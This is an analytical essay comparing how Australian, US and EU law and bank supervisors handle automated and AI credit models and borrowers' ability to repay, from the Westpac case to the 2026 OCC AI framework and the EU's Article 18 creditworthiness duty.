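Gleeson agreed that a lender who fails to make a proper assessment breaks the law, but thought Westpac had made one. The formula used the applicant's own income, debts and proposed repayments, and a benchmark for their type of household. ASIC had described borrowers whom the rules might wrongly pass, such as people with high medical costs, but had not shown that the rules had wrongly passed anyone. Lee added that Parliament should spell out any duty that carries a penalty. If a lender may disregard some of the information it collects, it needs to know which parts it must use, and the Act did not specify them.

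All three judges sided with Westpac on a second complaint, which concerned 154,351 loans on which borrowers at first paid only interest. Westpac tested whether these borrowers could afford repayments spread over the whole term, although they would have to repay the debt in the shorter period left after the interest-only years. For one borrower, the bank tested a repayment of $6,267 a month when the later repayments would be $7,709, or 23% more. Even Middleton considered this a legitimate choice of method, since no single figure describes repayments that change over the life of a loan.

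### Was the benchmark more reliable than the borrowers?

The best defence of Westpac is that applicants tend to understate their spending, because they want the loan and few people keep careful accounts. About 80% of the borrowers declared living costs no higher than the benchmark, even though most households spend more than that. ASIC now tells lenders that if more than half their borrowers report spending at or below the benchmark, the figures are probably too low. By that test, Westpac's applicants were understating their costs on a large scale, and the benchmark gave the bank a more cautious estimate for roughly 210,000 loans. If the bank had used the declared figures, it would have approved more people like household B, some of whom actually spent much more than $2,000.

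That argument doesn't cover the other 52,000 or so loans, on which borrowers declared more than the benchmark. Mortgage applicants have little reason to exaggerate their spending, so a high figure is much more believable than a low one. On these loans, the declared figures gave the bank information that the benchmark could not, but the formula didn't use them.

Middleton described how a lender could use both sources, applying the benchmark when it is higher than the declared figure and asking further questions when it is lower. In the example, a credit officer would look at A as well as B. For Westpac this would have meant extra questions on about 1,300 loans a month, a modest burden for a large bank. Many of those borrowers would still have had a surplus on their own figures, or expenses they could easily cut.

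### What another lender could do under the same duty

The judgments leave lenders free to replace one method of assessment with a worse one, within limits. A lender that approved people solely because a model predicted they would be profitable would fail even Perram's test, because it would not be assessing whether they could meet their obligations. A model that predicts default is much harder to rule out. Perram accepted that a rule for measuring default risk also measures whether borrowers can meet their obligations, while Middleton thought it does not necessarily do so.

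A model that predicts default would approve the British payday customer who repaid £295 on time and then could not pay her rent. If a court accepted the model as an assessment, the lender would meet its first duty but protect her less than a crude comparison of income and spending would.

The duty about results would still apply, since a loan that leaves someone unable to pay the rent probably causes substantial hardship. But a regulator has to prove this borrower by borrower, and ASIC gave up trying to prove it for even a few of Westpac's loans. The loan must also be *likely* to cause trouble, and the judges did not have to decide how likely. If "likely" means more likely than not, a 30% chance of default, like applicant B's in the first example of this kind, would not make a loan unsuitable.

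### Guidance, a failed repeal and AI

In July 2020 ASIC decided not to take the case to the High Court, according to Money Management's *ASIC runs up white flag on Westpac responsible lending* (2020). ASIC had already rewritten its guidance in December 2019, between the two judgments. The new version describes a benchmark as a test of whether declared spending is plausible, not a way of verifying it. ASIC advises lenders to consider adding a margin to a low benchmark and to ask separately about costs it omits, such as school fees and health insurance. The benchmark now varies with income, and for some poorer households it falls below the Australian poverty line, so ASIC suggests checking their expenses more thoroughly. The guidance isn't binding, and Perram had held that ASIC's advice could not change what the Act means.

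The government then tried to remove most of the duty, even though a royal commission into banking misconduct had concluded in 2019 that the law needed no change and banks should apply it. The *National Consumer Credit Protection Amendment (Supporting Economic Recovery) Bill 2020* (Parliament of Australia, 2020) would have kept the duty only for very small loans and consumer leases. Treasury's *Government extends credit relief for small businesses* (2021) argued that the bill would make borrowing cheaper and quicker and help the economy recover from the pandemic. The House of Representatives passed it in March 2021. According to Logan, Sneyd and Carnevale's *Will they or won't they?* (2021), the government needed three of five independent and minor-party votes in the Senate, and two of the five were reportedly opposed. The bill never became law.

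The 2009 duty therefore still governs automated lending, and ASIC updated its guidance in November 2026 to clarify how the duty applies to retirees, according to its *Regulatory tracker 2026* (2026). That month the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, kept the buffer it expects at three percentage points, according to Tchetchenian (2026), in *APRA to retain 3% buffer while flagging rise in high-risk lending*. A larger buffer protects every borrower a little, but household A would still pass on the benchmark with $300 to spare, even though it is $800 short on its own figures.

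ASIC has also begun to examine how lenders manage AI. Its report *Beware the gap* (2024) reviewed 23 financial firms. *AI and Your Obligations as an Australian Financial Services Licensee* (2024), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls, and that one firm's credit model worried the regulator. *Regulator puts bank cost-of-living misconduct atop 2027 priorities* (Martin, 2026) reports that ASIC's enforcement priorities for 2027 include harm to consumers from AI. Since October 2026, a code of practice for non-bank lenders has included standards for AI, but they apply only to firms that sign it (Martin, *Non-bank lender code of practice takes effect across Australia*, 2026).

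Good governance of a model doesn't determine what the model must assess. The government could specify that without a new Act, because it can already define by regulation further circumstances in which a loan is unsuitable. For example, a regulation might treat a loan as unsuitable if the borrower's verified spending leaves too little for the repayments, unless the lender has established what the borrower can give up.

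## United States bank supervision: from the 1997 scorecard guidance to the 2026 AI framework

American bank supervisors examine credit models mostly for the risk that a model will lose the bank money, whereas Australian lenders must consider whether a loan would cause the borrower substantial hardship. The supervisors' first duty is to keep banks solvent, and a bank that misjudges thousands of borrowers can fail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and, with the Federal Reserve, broader guidance on models in 2011. It withdrew both documents in April 2026, when new guidance came out, and gave its examiners a framework for artificial intelligence that November.

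A test case helps in judging these documents. Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model on profit and approves 1,000 people like applicant B, each with a 30% chance of default and an expected profit of $82. A year later, 300 have defaulted and the bank has earned $82,000, as forecast. Half the borrowers had as much to lose from default as B1, and the rest had as little to lose as B2. On the earlier figures, the first group lost $80,000 in total and the second gained $25,000, leaving borrowers as a whole $55,000 worse off. To catch this harm, an examiner would have to object to a model that worked as the bank intended.

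### 1997: scorecards on the wrong customers

In May 1997 the OCC wrote to national banks because its examiners had found some of them using scorecards badly. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists the problems. Some banks had not trained staff to monitor their scorecards, or had computer systems too poor to track them. Others overrode the scorecards' decisions too often, used characteristics that might discriminate, or applied scorecards to products, places or groups of applicants they were not developed for.

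Using a scorecard on the wrong customers is the closest of these to the problem of lending to people like B. In the OCC's example, a scorecard built on small-business loans under $250,000 may be unsafe for judging applicants who want $1 million. A bank entering a new market could use an old scorecard temporarily if it compared the new applicants with the old ones beforehand or within about three months. That check would help with a profit model that extrapolates from customers who passed an older, stricter test, but it would work slowly, because the creditworthiness of accepted applicants normally takes 18 to 24 months to become clear. It wouldn't help in the test case, where the forecast for people like B was right.

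The OCC also told examiners to look at overrides. It measured low-side overrides as the number of people approved with scores below the cut-off, divided by everyone who scored below it. Suppose 4,000 applicants fall below a bank's credit-score cut-off and the bank approves 1,000 of them because they rank highly on a profit model. The override rate is 25%, and an examiner would probably ask why. If the bank replaces the credit-score cut-off with a profit-score cut-off that the same 1,000 people pass, the override rate falls to zero. The rate measures how often a bank approves people its own model would reject, whatever that model selects for.

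The OCC's 1997 guidance already discussed profit scoring. It mentioned models that identify the most profitable groups for marketing, and described a bank that screens card applicants with two scores, one for credit risk and one for how large a balance they are likely to carry. Such a bank turns away some reliable people who clear their balance every month, and accepts some with low credit scores who will probably stay in debt. These are the same cases as applicants A and B. The OCC's only advice was to adjust the bank's monitoring reports to cover both scores. It did not suggest checking whether the people with low scores could manage the debt.

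The OCC also described miscalibration, the problem that later affected Upstart's loans. In its example, a score that used to mean 60 good accounts for each bad one now means 30. The share of bad accounts has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, yet developers often consider such a scorecard valid because it still ranks borrowers correctly. Even when the ranking also weakens, the OCC let the bank decide whether to replace the scorecard based on its tolerance for risk, the volume of business it wanted, and the cost of a new scorecard compared with the losses from the old one, none of which includes the additional defaulters' own losses.

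### 2011: incorrect or misused output

After the financial crisis, supervisors widened their attention from scorecards to all quantitative models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, became the standard reference, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. It introduced a formal definition of model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs".

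The definition covers both errors in a model, such as bad data or a faulty assumption, and the use of a sound model for something it was not designed to do. Banks were to guard against both through "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. They were also to compare forecasts with outcomes and review every model at least once a year.

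These checks would have protected borrowers in some cases. In the earlier example, a model estimated a 15% chance of default when the true risk was 20%, and the lender lost $18 a loan while B1 lost $40. A bank that compared its forecasts with its results would find the error, raise its estimate and stop making those loans to avoid its own losses.

The test case involves no error. Whether the bank has misused the model depends on the model's purpose, which the bank itself defines in the statement of purpose that the guidance recommends. If that purpose is to rank applicants by expected profit, then approving them on that basis is the intended use. An examiner would have a better case against a bank that built a model to predict default and then relied on it as proof that customers could afford their loans.

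The definition also doesn't specify whose adverse consequences count, but the examples that follow it are financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, all of which happen to the bank. Including reputation gave examiners some room to consider harm to borrowers, since a bank's reputation can suffer if it becomes known for ruining its customers. But the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced the guidance, now carries a notice that reputational risk has not been part of the Federal Reserve's examinations since June 2025.

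In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that people who use a model seldom challenge results that benefit them, and may assume that model risk is low because the results look good for the bank. They wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well. In the test case, the managers of the loan business would have no complaints about $82,000 of profit. An independent critic might, but the guidance gave that critic no reason to look at what happened to the borrowers.

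### April 2026: adverse financial consequences

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin to national banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 guidance on scorecards. SR 26-2 keeps a general caution about using a model beyond its intended purpose, but it does not address overrides, cut-offs or customers chosen for the balances they carry.

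| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences that count as model risk | "Adverse" | "Adverse financial" |
| Where they come from | Decisions based on incorrect or misused output | Anything "associated with models", including decisions based on output |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods, leaving out simple arithmetic and most fixed rules |
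| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Status | Banks "should ensure" their policies are consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The 2011 definition does not cover the test case because it requires the model's output to be incorrect or misused. The agencies dropped that requirement in 2026, so in principle an accurate model used as intended can now carry model risk. But they also added the word "financial", and their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed decisions by management. B1's lost tenancy and court costs are financial, and the definition does not specify whose finances matter. It is hard to read it as including borrowers' losses, however, because the agencies describe the purpose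 of model risk management as handling the risks that the bank itself faces. A definition that mentioned customers and left out both the 2011 requirement and the word "financial" would cover the test case.

How much scrutiny a model gets now depends on its "materiality", which combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure to it. A bank can measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio. If a bank with $100 billion in assets has lent $50 million in loans of $500, it could reasonably class the model as immaterial because the portfolio is only 0.05% of its assets, even though the model has decided 100,000 loans. The bank may then need to do little more than list the model and watch its performance. The agencies also generally consider models that manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements riskier than other models. On that basis, a model that picks which existing customers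 to offer more credit could rank low, although such top-ups were the main source of profit at the British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks above the $30 billion threshold, but it can also apply to a smaller bank that uses unusually many or unusually complex models, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. A small bank that makes loans nationwide through a platform like Upstart's might well fall under it. The agencies also expect banks to validate models they buy from vendors, although a vendor may keep its code and data secret.

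The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. It would therefore probably not cover an affordability check like Westpac's, which subtracted loan repayments and living costs from income, though it would cover a profit model used alongside the check. Subtraction rarely goes wrong, so the exclusion is sensible if the aim is to control mathematical error, but less so if a badly chosen rule can harm as many borrowers as a badly built model.

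The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. They expect a bank's ordinary risk management to cover these systems. Other machine-learning models remain in scope, including nearly all the credit models discussed so far, so RealClearMarkets' opinion article *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) overstates the exclusion when it describes it as carving AI out of the rulebook. SR 26-2 defines neither generative nor agentic AI, so the boundary may be hard to draw in practice. Affirm's new model, for example, is a transformer, like the models behind chatbots, but it predicts repayment instead of writing text. A bank with a similar model would probably have to treat it as an ordinary model.

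The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is less of a change than it looks, because guidance never had the force of law, and the agencies had already adopted rules saying so in 2021. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. In the test case, the bank's practices are safe for the bank, so an examiner could act only if the loans had broken a law.

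### The case for flexibility

The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on real risks. The concern about burden had some basis, since in 2025 the agency had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners thought it did.

Heavy procedures can also hurt borrowers by delaying fixes to a model that is going wrong, as the CFPB's review of Upstart's changes might have done in 2022. Better models can also prevent harm. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists fewer loans to people who cannot repay among the benefits of machine learning. But flexible guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model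 risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

For approved borrowers, the change in April was therefore a modest loss. They still have no protection against models that are accurate and profitable but harmful. They have lost some protection against inaccurate models, because banks are no longer expected to review their models every year and examiners have less to cite when a bank neglects its forecasts. Big banks will probably keep checking their models, because wrong forecasts cost them money.

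Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have some of the tools they need even without new rules. The OCC's April bulletin said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. In May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan, and in August campaigners were still criticising the agencies for promising one while banks adopted the technology.

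### November 2026: the framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. Following an executive order, it calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that covers whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, plus its promise and advancing capabilities (OCC, 2026). A fairly ordinary machine-learning credit model could therefore qualify, as the name doesn't imply a system cleverer than people.

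Credit decisions come first in the OCC's list of uses that examiners may review. But the OCC notes that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers other models. The test case would fall squarely within the framework only if the bank used something like an AI agent that reads applicants' bank statements and approves loans, with instructions to raise profit. The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars, and the agent would do well on all of them.

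| Pillar | What examiners consider | The agent in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | The bank permits it to approve profitable loans, and it does |
| Risk | What follows if its output is not fit for purpose | The forecasts were right |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | It stayed within its permissions |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named executive sees profits on target |
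| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect and recover from failures | Nothing failed |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | They work |

The framework does rank risks better than the April guidance. Under SR 26-2, a more complex model carries more inherent risk, and most fixed rules don't count as models. Under the November framework, a bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it. A simple agent that can move money may then be classified as riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents.

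The framework also mentions customers explicitly. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists "customer and financial impact" and whether a decision can be reversed among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use of AI. Monitoring may extend to rare events that could cause material harm, and reports to management may include compensation for customers. An examiner could use these points to ask the bank in the test case what happened to the 300 people who defaulted, and no other document in this series gives as good a basis for that question.

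It is a narrow one, because the OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse", a condition much like the one in 2011. A loan that earned what the bank expected involves neither. A bank could change this by stating in the agent's purpose that the agent must not approve loans customers can't afford. Approving such a loan would then be a failure, and the six pillars would apply to it. The OCC doesn't suggest that banks add this requirement.

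Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no expectations for banks and that they do not have to assess themselves against it. But Morrison Foerster advises clients that the framework gives an idea of what examiners may ask about, and banks' lawyers will probably read it for that purpose.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. Pape (2026) describes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* how, the same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year. Attorneys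 general brought the cases against Santander and Credit Acceptance, and have so far done more than bank examiners about harmful approvals.

### Better Markets and the people who are refused

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, published the most detailed criticism. In its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), submitted in August to a separate inquiry into AI, it objected that the agencies' April guidance covered familiar statistical models but exempted the least understood ones. In 2011 the agencies had listed complexity and uncertainty among the things that increase model risk, but in 2026 they gave novelty and rapid change as reasons for leaving systems out. This criticism of the agencies' logic seems right to me, but even if the guidance covered generative AI, the test case would still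 pass its definition.

After the November framework appeared, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported three further complaints from the group. The first was that the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The second was that it omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Morrison Foerster's summary does mention boards and accountable executives, but only as something a bank "may" arrange, so the complaint is fair if it means that the OCC made responsibility optional. The third was that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. This complaint also has some basis, since the OCC tells examiners that banks need not set a separate appetite for AI risk, while according to the summary, boards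 may set one.

Better Markets proposes that lenders be allowed to use a model only if they give a specific, accurate reason for every refusal. It also wants them to test for discrimination before and after a model goes into use, search for less discriminatory alternatives, submit to independent audits, and keep the records needed to reconstruct any decision. Most of these proposals concern rejected applicants. A borrower like B1, who got the loan, would receive no explanation. The records could still help B1 by giving investigators the kind of evidence that the states found in Credit Acceptance's forecasts. Audits would also help if the auditors looked at what happened to borrowers as well as at approval rates.

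Existing law has the same emphasis. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons, and prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and some other characteristics. Better Markets cites Massachusetts' $2.5 million settlement in 2025 with Earnest, a student-loan company whose model used default rates at applicants' colleges and so penalised graduates of historically Black colleges. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned of similar risks in November 2026, because rent and employment records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders may not use.

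A profit model that harms the people it approves can do well under these rules. The model Dobbie and colleagues trained would have approved more immigrants and older people than the lender's staff did, so a test of approval rates would have favoured it, whether or not the loans helped anyone. Fair-lending law covers some harmful approvals, and courts have allowed borrowers to sue over "reverse redlining", where a lender aims abusive loans at minority neighbourhoods. But the borrowers must show unequal treatment, and a lender that harms people of every race at the same rate has not discriminated. Approved borrowers receive disclosures that include the APR, and often a notice that they got worse terms than other customers because of their credit record. Neither document gives the default rate on similar loans.

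### Where American lenders must check that a borrower can repay

The OCC's November framework leaves a bank's legal duties unchanged, so a customer like B1 depends on whether some law requires the lender to check affordability. U.S. law requires this check only for some types of loan.

| Loan | Federal duty to check ability to repay | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Yes, since 2014 | Most living costs |
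| Credit card | Yes, since 2010 | Whether the borrower can ever clear the balance |
| Payday loan | No. The CFPB revoked its 2017 rule in 2020 | Everything |
| Car loan | No general duty. National banks may not rely mainly on repossession | Most of the borrower's budget |
| Unsecured personal loan | No general duty | Everything |

Congress created the mortgage duty in 2010, after lenders had made many home loans that borrowers could repay only if house prices kept rising. A lender must make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay, using verified information on income or assets, employment, existing debts and credit history. If the lender doesn't, the borrower can sue and can raise the failure as a defence against foreclosure. The required factors don't include ordinary spending, so Westpac's household A, which has high living costs, would be no safer with an American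 lender.

Most lenders protect themselves by making "qualified mortgages", which the law presumes to be affordable. Under the CFPB's 2020 definition, a typical loan qualifies if it has no risky features, the lender has considered the borrower's income and debts, and the APR is less than 2.25 percentage points above the average for similar loans. If the APR is less than 1.5 points above that average, borrowers can't contest the presumption. The CFPB replaced a fixed limit on debt relative to income with this price test, reasoning that a low price indicates a low risk of default.

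The rule uses a loan's price, which is the lender's estimate of its own risk, as a measure of the borrower's risk. This works better for mortgages than it would for most loans because a foreclosure usually costs both lender and borrower a great deal. The rule also makes the high-price strategy that brought in applicant B legally risky, since an expensive mortgage loses the presumption. The limit is loose, however. If each foreclosure costs a lender 30% of the balance, an extra 1.5 percentage points of interest covers the losses from about five more foreclosures a year per hundred loans.

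A 2009 law requires credit card issuers to consider whether an applicant can make the minimum monthly payments. Suppose a card has a $5,000 limit and a 24% APR, and the minimum payment is the month's interest plus 1% of the balance. The first payment on a full balance is $150, so an applicant with $160 to spare each month passes. If she borrows the full $5,000, buys nothing more and always pays the minimum, she takes almost six years to halve the debt and pays about $5,000 in interest over that time. The bank the OCC described in 1997 looked for people who would carry large balances, and it could choose her and comply with the law.

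For payday loans, the CFPB wrote a rule in 2017 that came close to the British one. It would have required lenders to determine, for most short-term loans, that the customer could repay and still cover basic living expenses without borrowing again within 30 days. The British customer with £150 to spare and £295 to repay would have failed this test. The CFPB revoked that part in July 2020, before lenders had to comply, because it decided that the evidence behind it, including a survey of how well borrowers predicted their time in debt, was too weak. The Indiana experiment by Allcott and colleagues, published the following year, partly supports each side, since experienced borrowers predicted their borrowing correctly and newer ones did not. A separate part of the rule survived and stops a lender from trying to withdraw money from a customer's account after two failed attempts in a row unless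 the customer gives new permission, although the CFPB announced in 2025 that enforcing it would not be a priority.

Car and personal loans have no equivalent. The closest is a 2004 OCC rule that forbids national banks to make consumer loans based mainly on the value of the collateral without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. It would stop a bank from lending in the hope of repossessing the car, but it would not clearly stop one that expected to collect through instalments, late fees and lawsuits. It also wouldn't apply to unsecured loans, which have no collateral, or to nonbank lenders like Credit Acceptance.

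Price caps partly fill the gap. Federal law caps the annual rate on most loans to service members at 36%, and many states have their own caps. These caps make some risky loans unprofitable, as the British cap did, but a 36% cap would still allow applicant B's loan if B repaid the $1,000 and $360 in interest in one payment at the end of the year.

The federal banking agencies did once address borrowers' ability to repay across every kind of consumer loan. In January 2001 guidance on subprime lending, they told examiners to treat loans to subprime borrowers as generally unsafe if the borrowers had not shown they could repay from sources other than the collateral. They also described making unaffordable loans based on a borrower's assets as a sign of predatory lending. Under this guidance, an examiner could have objected to some of the loans in the test case, depending on the borrowers' incomes,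 even though the bank made money.

The 2001 guidance is not among the documents that the OCC withdrew in April 2026, but it has limited force. The agencies aimed it mainly at banks whose subprime lending was at least a quarter of their core capital, so a large bank could run a sizeable programme below that level. Under their 2021 rules, the agencies also can't base criticism of a bank on guidance. And the 2001 guidance has never applied to the finance companies that make many of the country's riskiest car and personal loans, and no federal banking agency examines those companies for safety.

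## The European Union: a duty to refuse credit, and AI rules postponed to 2027

American law lets a bank make an unsecured personal loan without checking that the borrower can afford it. The European Union (EU) now requires this check for almost every consumer loan of up to €100,000, and the lender must refuse anyone who fails it. The EU also classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk artificial intelligence, though the resulting duties don't begin until December 2027.

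The duty to refuse credit comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive. Member states had to pass national laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The previous directive, from 2008, did not cover loans below €200 or interest-free credit, so it largely excluded payday loans and "buy now, pay later" credit. It also did not specify what a lender should do when a borrower failed a creditworthiness check.

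### What Article 18 requires

Article 18 requires the lender to assess the consumer's creditworthiness thoroughly before signing an agreement. The lender must do this "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. It may grant the loan only if the result indicates that the consumer's obligations are "likely to be met in the manner required under that agreement".

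The last part of that phrase matters for lenders that profit when borrowers pay late or default. Credit Acceptance's forecasts include money from repossessed cars and lawsuits, but a borrower whose car goes to auction has not repaid in the manner the agreement required. Neither have the Malawian phone customers whose late fees kept their lender profitable. A European lender can't count either outcome as a success when it decides whether repayment is likely.

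Article 18 also limits what the lender may look at.

| Data | Position under Article 18 |
|---|---|
| Income, spending, assets, debts and other financial commitments | Allowed, if necessary and proportionate to the loan |
| Credit databases | Allowed, and expected where necessary |
| Credit history | Allowed, but never as the only basis |
| Health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, sex life | Barred |
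| Social networks | Barred as an external source |
| Education, type of phone, airtime purchases | Unclear |

Arroyo Amayuelas (2024), in *A Third Directive on Consumer Credit*, reads the article as allowing only financial and economic data. On that reading, a European lender could not do as Upstart did and consider an applicant's education. Langenbucher, who examined an earlier draft of the directive, doubts that restricting inputs achieves much, because a flexible model can infer an excluded characteristic from the others.

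The lender must verify the information where appropriate, and keep records of its procedures and the data it used. If it later discovers that it assessed a consumer badly, it may not cancel the loan or worsen its terms, unless the consumer knowingly hid or falsified information. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2014 that the lender must prove it carried out the check. This makes enforcement easier than in Australia, where the regulator gave up trying to show that even a few of Westpac's loans were unsuitable.

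Article 18 also requires the lender to reassess the borrower on updated information before any significant increase in the amount of credit. Germany used to exempt some increases, but the government's bill, published by the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, removes the exemption for ordinary consumer loans. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lenders also may not raise a card or overdraft limit without being asked. They may still advertise, so they can use a model trained on profit to choose which customers see an offer, but each customer who accepts a significantly larger loan has to pass a new check.

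### Does "likely" include a 70% chance?

Applicant B, the risky but profitable borrower in the first example, has a 30% chance of default and so a 70% chance of repaying. Most people would call a 70% chance likely, but Article 18 gives no figure for the word, and the figure chosen determines which borrowers it protects. B1 and B2 both fit B's description, but B1 loses on average from the loan once the chance of default passes 17%, while B2 gains on average until it reaches 40%.

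| Reading of "likely" | Highest chance of default allowed | Applicant B | Effect on B1 | Effect on B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 50% | Approve | No protection | Keeps access |
| Four chances in five | 20% | Refuse | Protection from nearly all harmful loans | Loses access above 20% |
| Nine chances in ten | 10% | Refuse | Protection from all harmful loans | Loses access above 10% |

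The loosest reading would hardly change what lenders do. On B's terms, the lender's own break-even probability of default is 41%, so it would stop lending before the law told it to. With a 50% limit, the law becomes stricter than the lender's self-interest only when

interest > loss on default + 2 × cost

If a $1,000 loan costs $50 to fund and handle and loses $400 on default, a lender would have to charge more than $500 in interest to profit from borrowers who are more likely than not to default. The directive requires countries to prevent excessive rates, for example through caps, and a cap would keep the interest on many loans below that amount. A 50% limit on default risk would then rarely stop a loan that a profit-seeking lender wanted to make.

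A 20% limit would greatly affect some existing lenders. Monedo's average Spanish customer, with a 39% chance of falling into serious arrears, would qualify for credit only under the loosest of the three readings.

B's 70% may also overstate the chance of repayment as the agreement requires, which is what Article 18 refers to, because lenders usually record a default only after a set number of days. If a fifth of borrowers like B who avoid default still pay an instalment late, only 56% of all such borrowers meet their obligations in full. If a third do, the share is 47%, and B fails even the loosest reading of the article. No lender would want to treat a payment two days late as a failure, and a court might not either, but a lender that earns much of its income from late fees would have trouble arguing that punctual payment was likely.

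Some lawyers might prefer to avoid probabilities altogether and read "likely" as the result of a budget calculation, in which repayment is likely if income covers living costs, existing debts and the new instalments. The text could support this reading because the assessment has to rest on income and expenses, and the recitals in the Council of the EU's text include the living costs of the borrower's whole household. Two applicants with B's score could then get opposite answers if only one has enough income to cover all these expenses.

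A lender using a statistical model would approve the British payday customer who repaid on time and then could not pay her rent, while a lender using a budget calculation would reject her. The condition for granting the loan mentions only obligations under that loan, which favours the statistical model. But the lender must make the assessment in her interest and to prevent over-indebtedness, which is hard to do while ignoring her rent. The budget calculation fits the article as a whole better, and it is closer to the British affordability rule, which explicitly counts a borrower's other payments.

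The recitals weaken this protection by allowing a lender to consider collateral or a guarantee when it judges whether the borrower can meet the obligations, whereas British lenders must ignore a third party's guarantee. A car lender that argued its right to repossess makes repayment more likely would have to explain how losing the car counts as repaying in the manner the agreement requires.

### How countries and regulators read the word

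Neither the EU nor the national authorities seem to have specified what probability of repayment counts as "likely". The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, issued its *Guidelines on creditworthiness assessment* in 2015 to help countries consistently apply mortgage law, which uses the same word. Its broader 2020 lending guidelines, to which the new directive's recitals refer, describe the information lenders should collect. Both let lenders decide what chance of default is acceptable. According to Arroyo Amayuelas, each country decides what procedures lenders use to conclude that repayment is likely, and what happens to a lender that ignores a negative result.

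Germany's previous law allowed an ordinary consumer loan if the check left no serious doubt that the borrower would repay as agreed, and required mortgage lenders to find that repayment was likely. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) reports that the new rules tighten the standard. In everyday language, "likely" might be a looser test than "no serious doubt", because a borrower with a 30% chance of default will probably repay, but there is still serious doubt. The new rules are presumably stricter because lenders must conclude that repayment is likely, instead of merely finding no strong reason to refuse.

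The German bill forbids a loan after a negative creditworthiness assessment but does not require one after a positive assessment, so a cautious bank may apply a stricter test. How much information a lender needs depends on the case. The bill cites the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling that lenders have some discretion over this, and that a borrower's own statements can be enough for some loans if documents support them. The Hamburg financial services research institute iff (2026) concludes that German law does not clearly define what lenders must ask, and that lenders' practice and the courts will have to settle it. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2025), the Green party, complained in parliament that vague terms left gaps in the assessment, especially for small loans.

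The Austrian government explains that the directive harmonises the law fully, so national rules may not depart from it even to protect consumers better. A national parliament therefore probably could not replace "likely" with "almost certain". But the recitals let countries issue guidance on criteria and methods, including limits on the size of a loan relative to income. Such a limit would stop some of the loans that a generous reading of "likely" allows. Monthio, a company that sells credit-checking software, reports in *CCD2 implementation. What has happened and what it means for lenders* that Denmark's Consumer Ombudsman published new guidance on credit in late November 2025.

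One ruling under the old directive supports a reading that protects the borrower. According to Legal 500, a guide to law firms, the Court of Justice decided in January 2024 that a national court could penalise a lender for failing to check a consumer's creditworthiness, even though the consumer had repaid the loan without complaint. The national court could, for example, deprive the lender of its interest. The payday customer who repaid on time could therefore have a claim.

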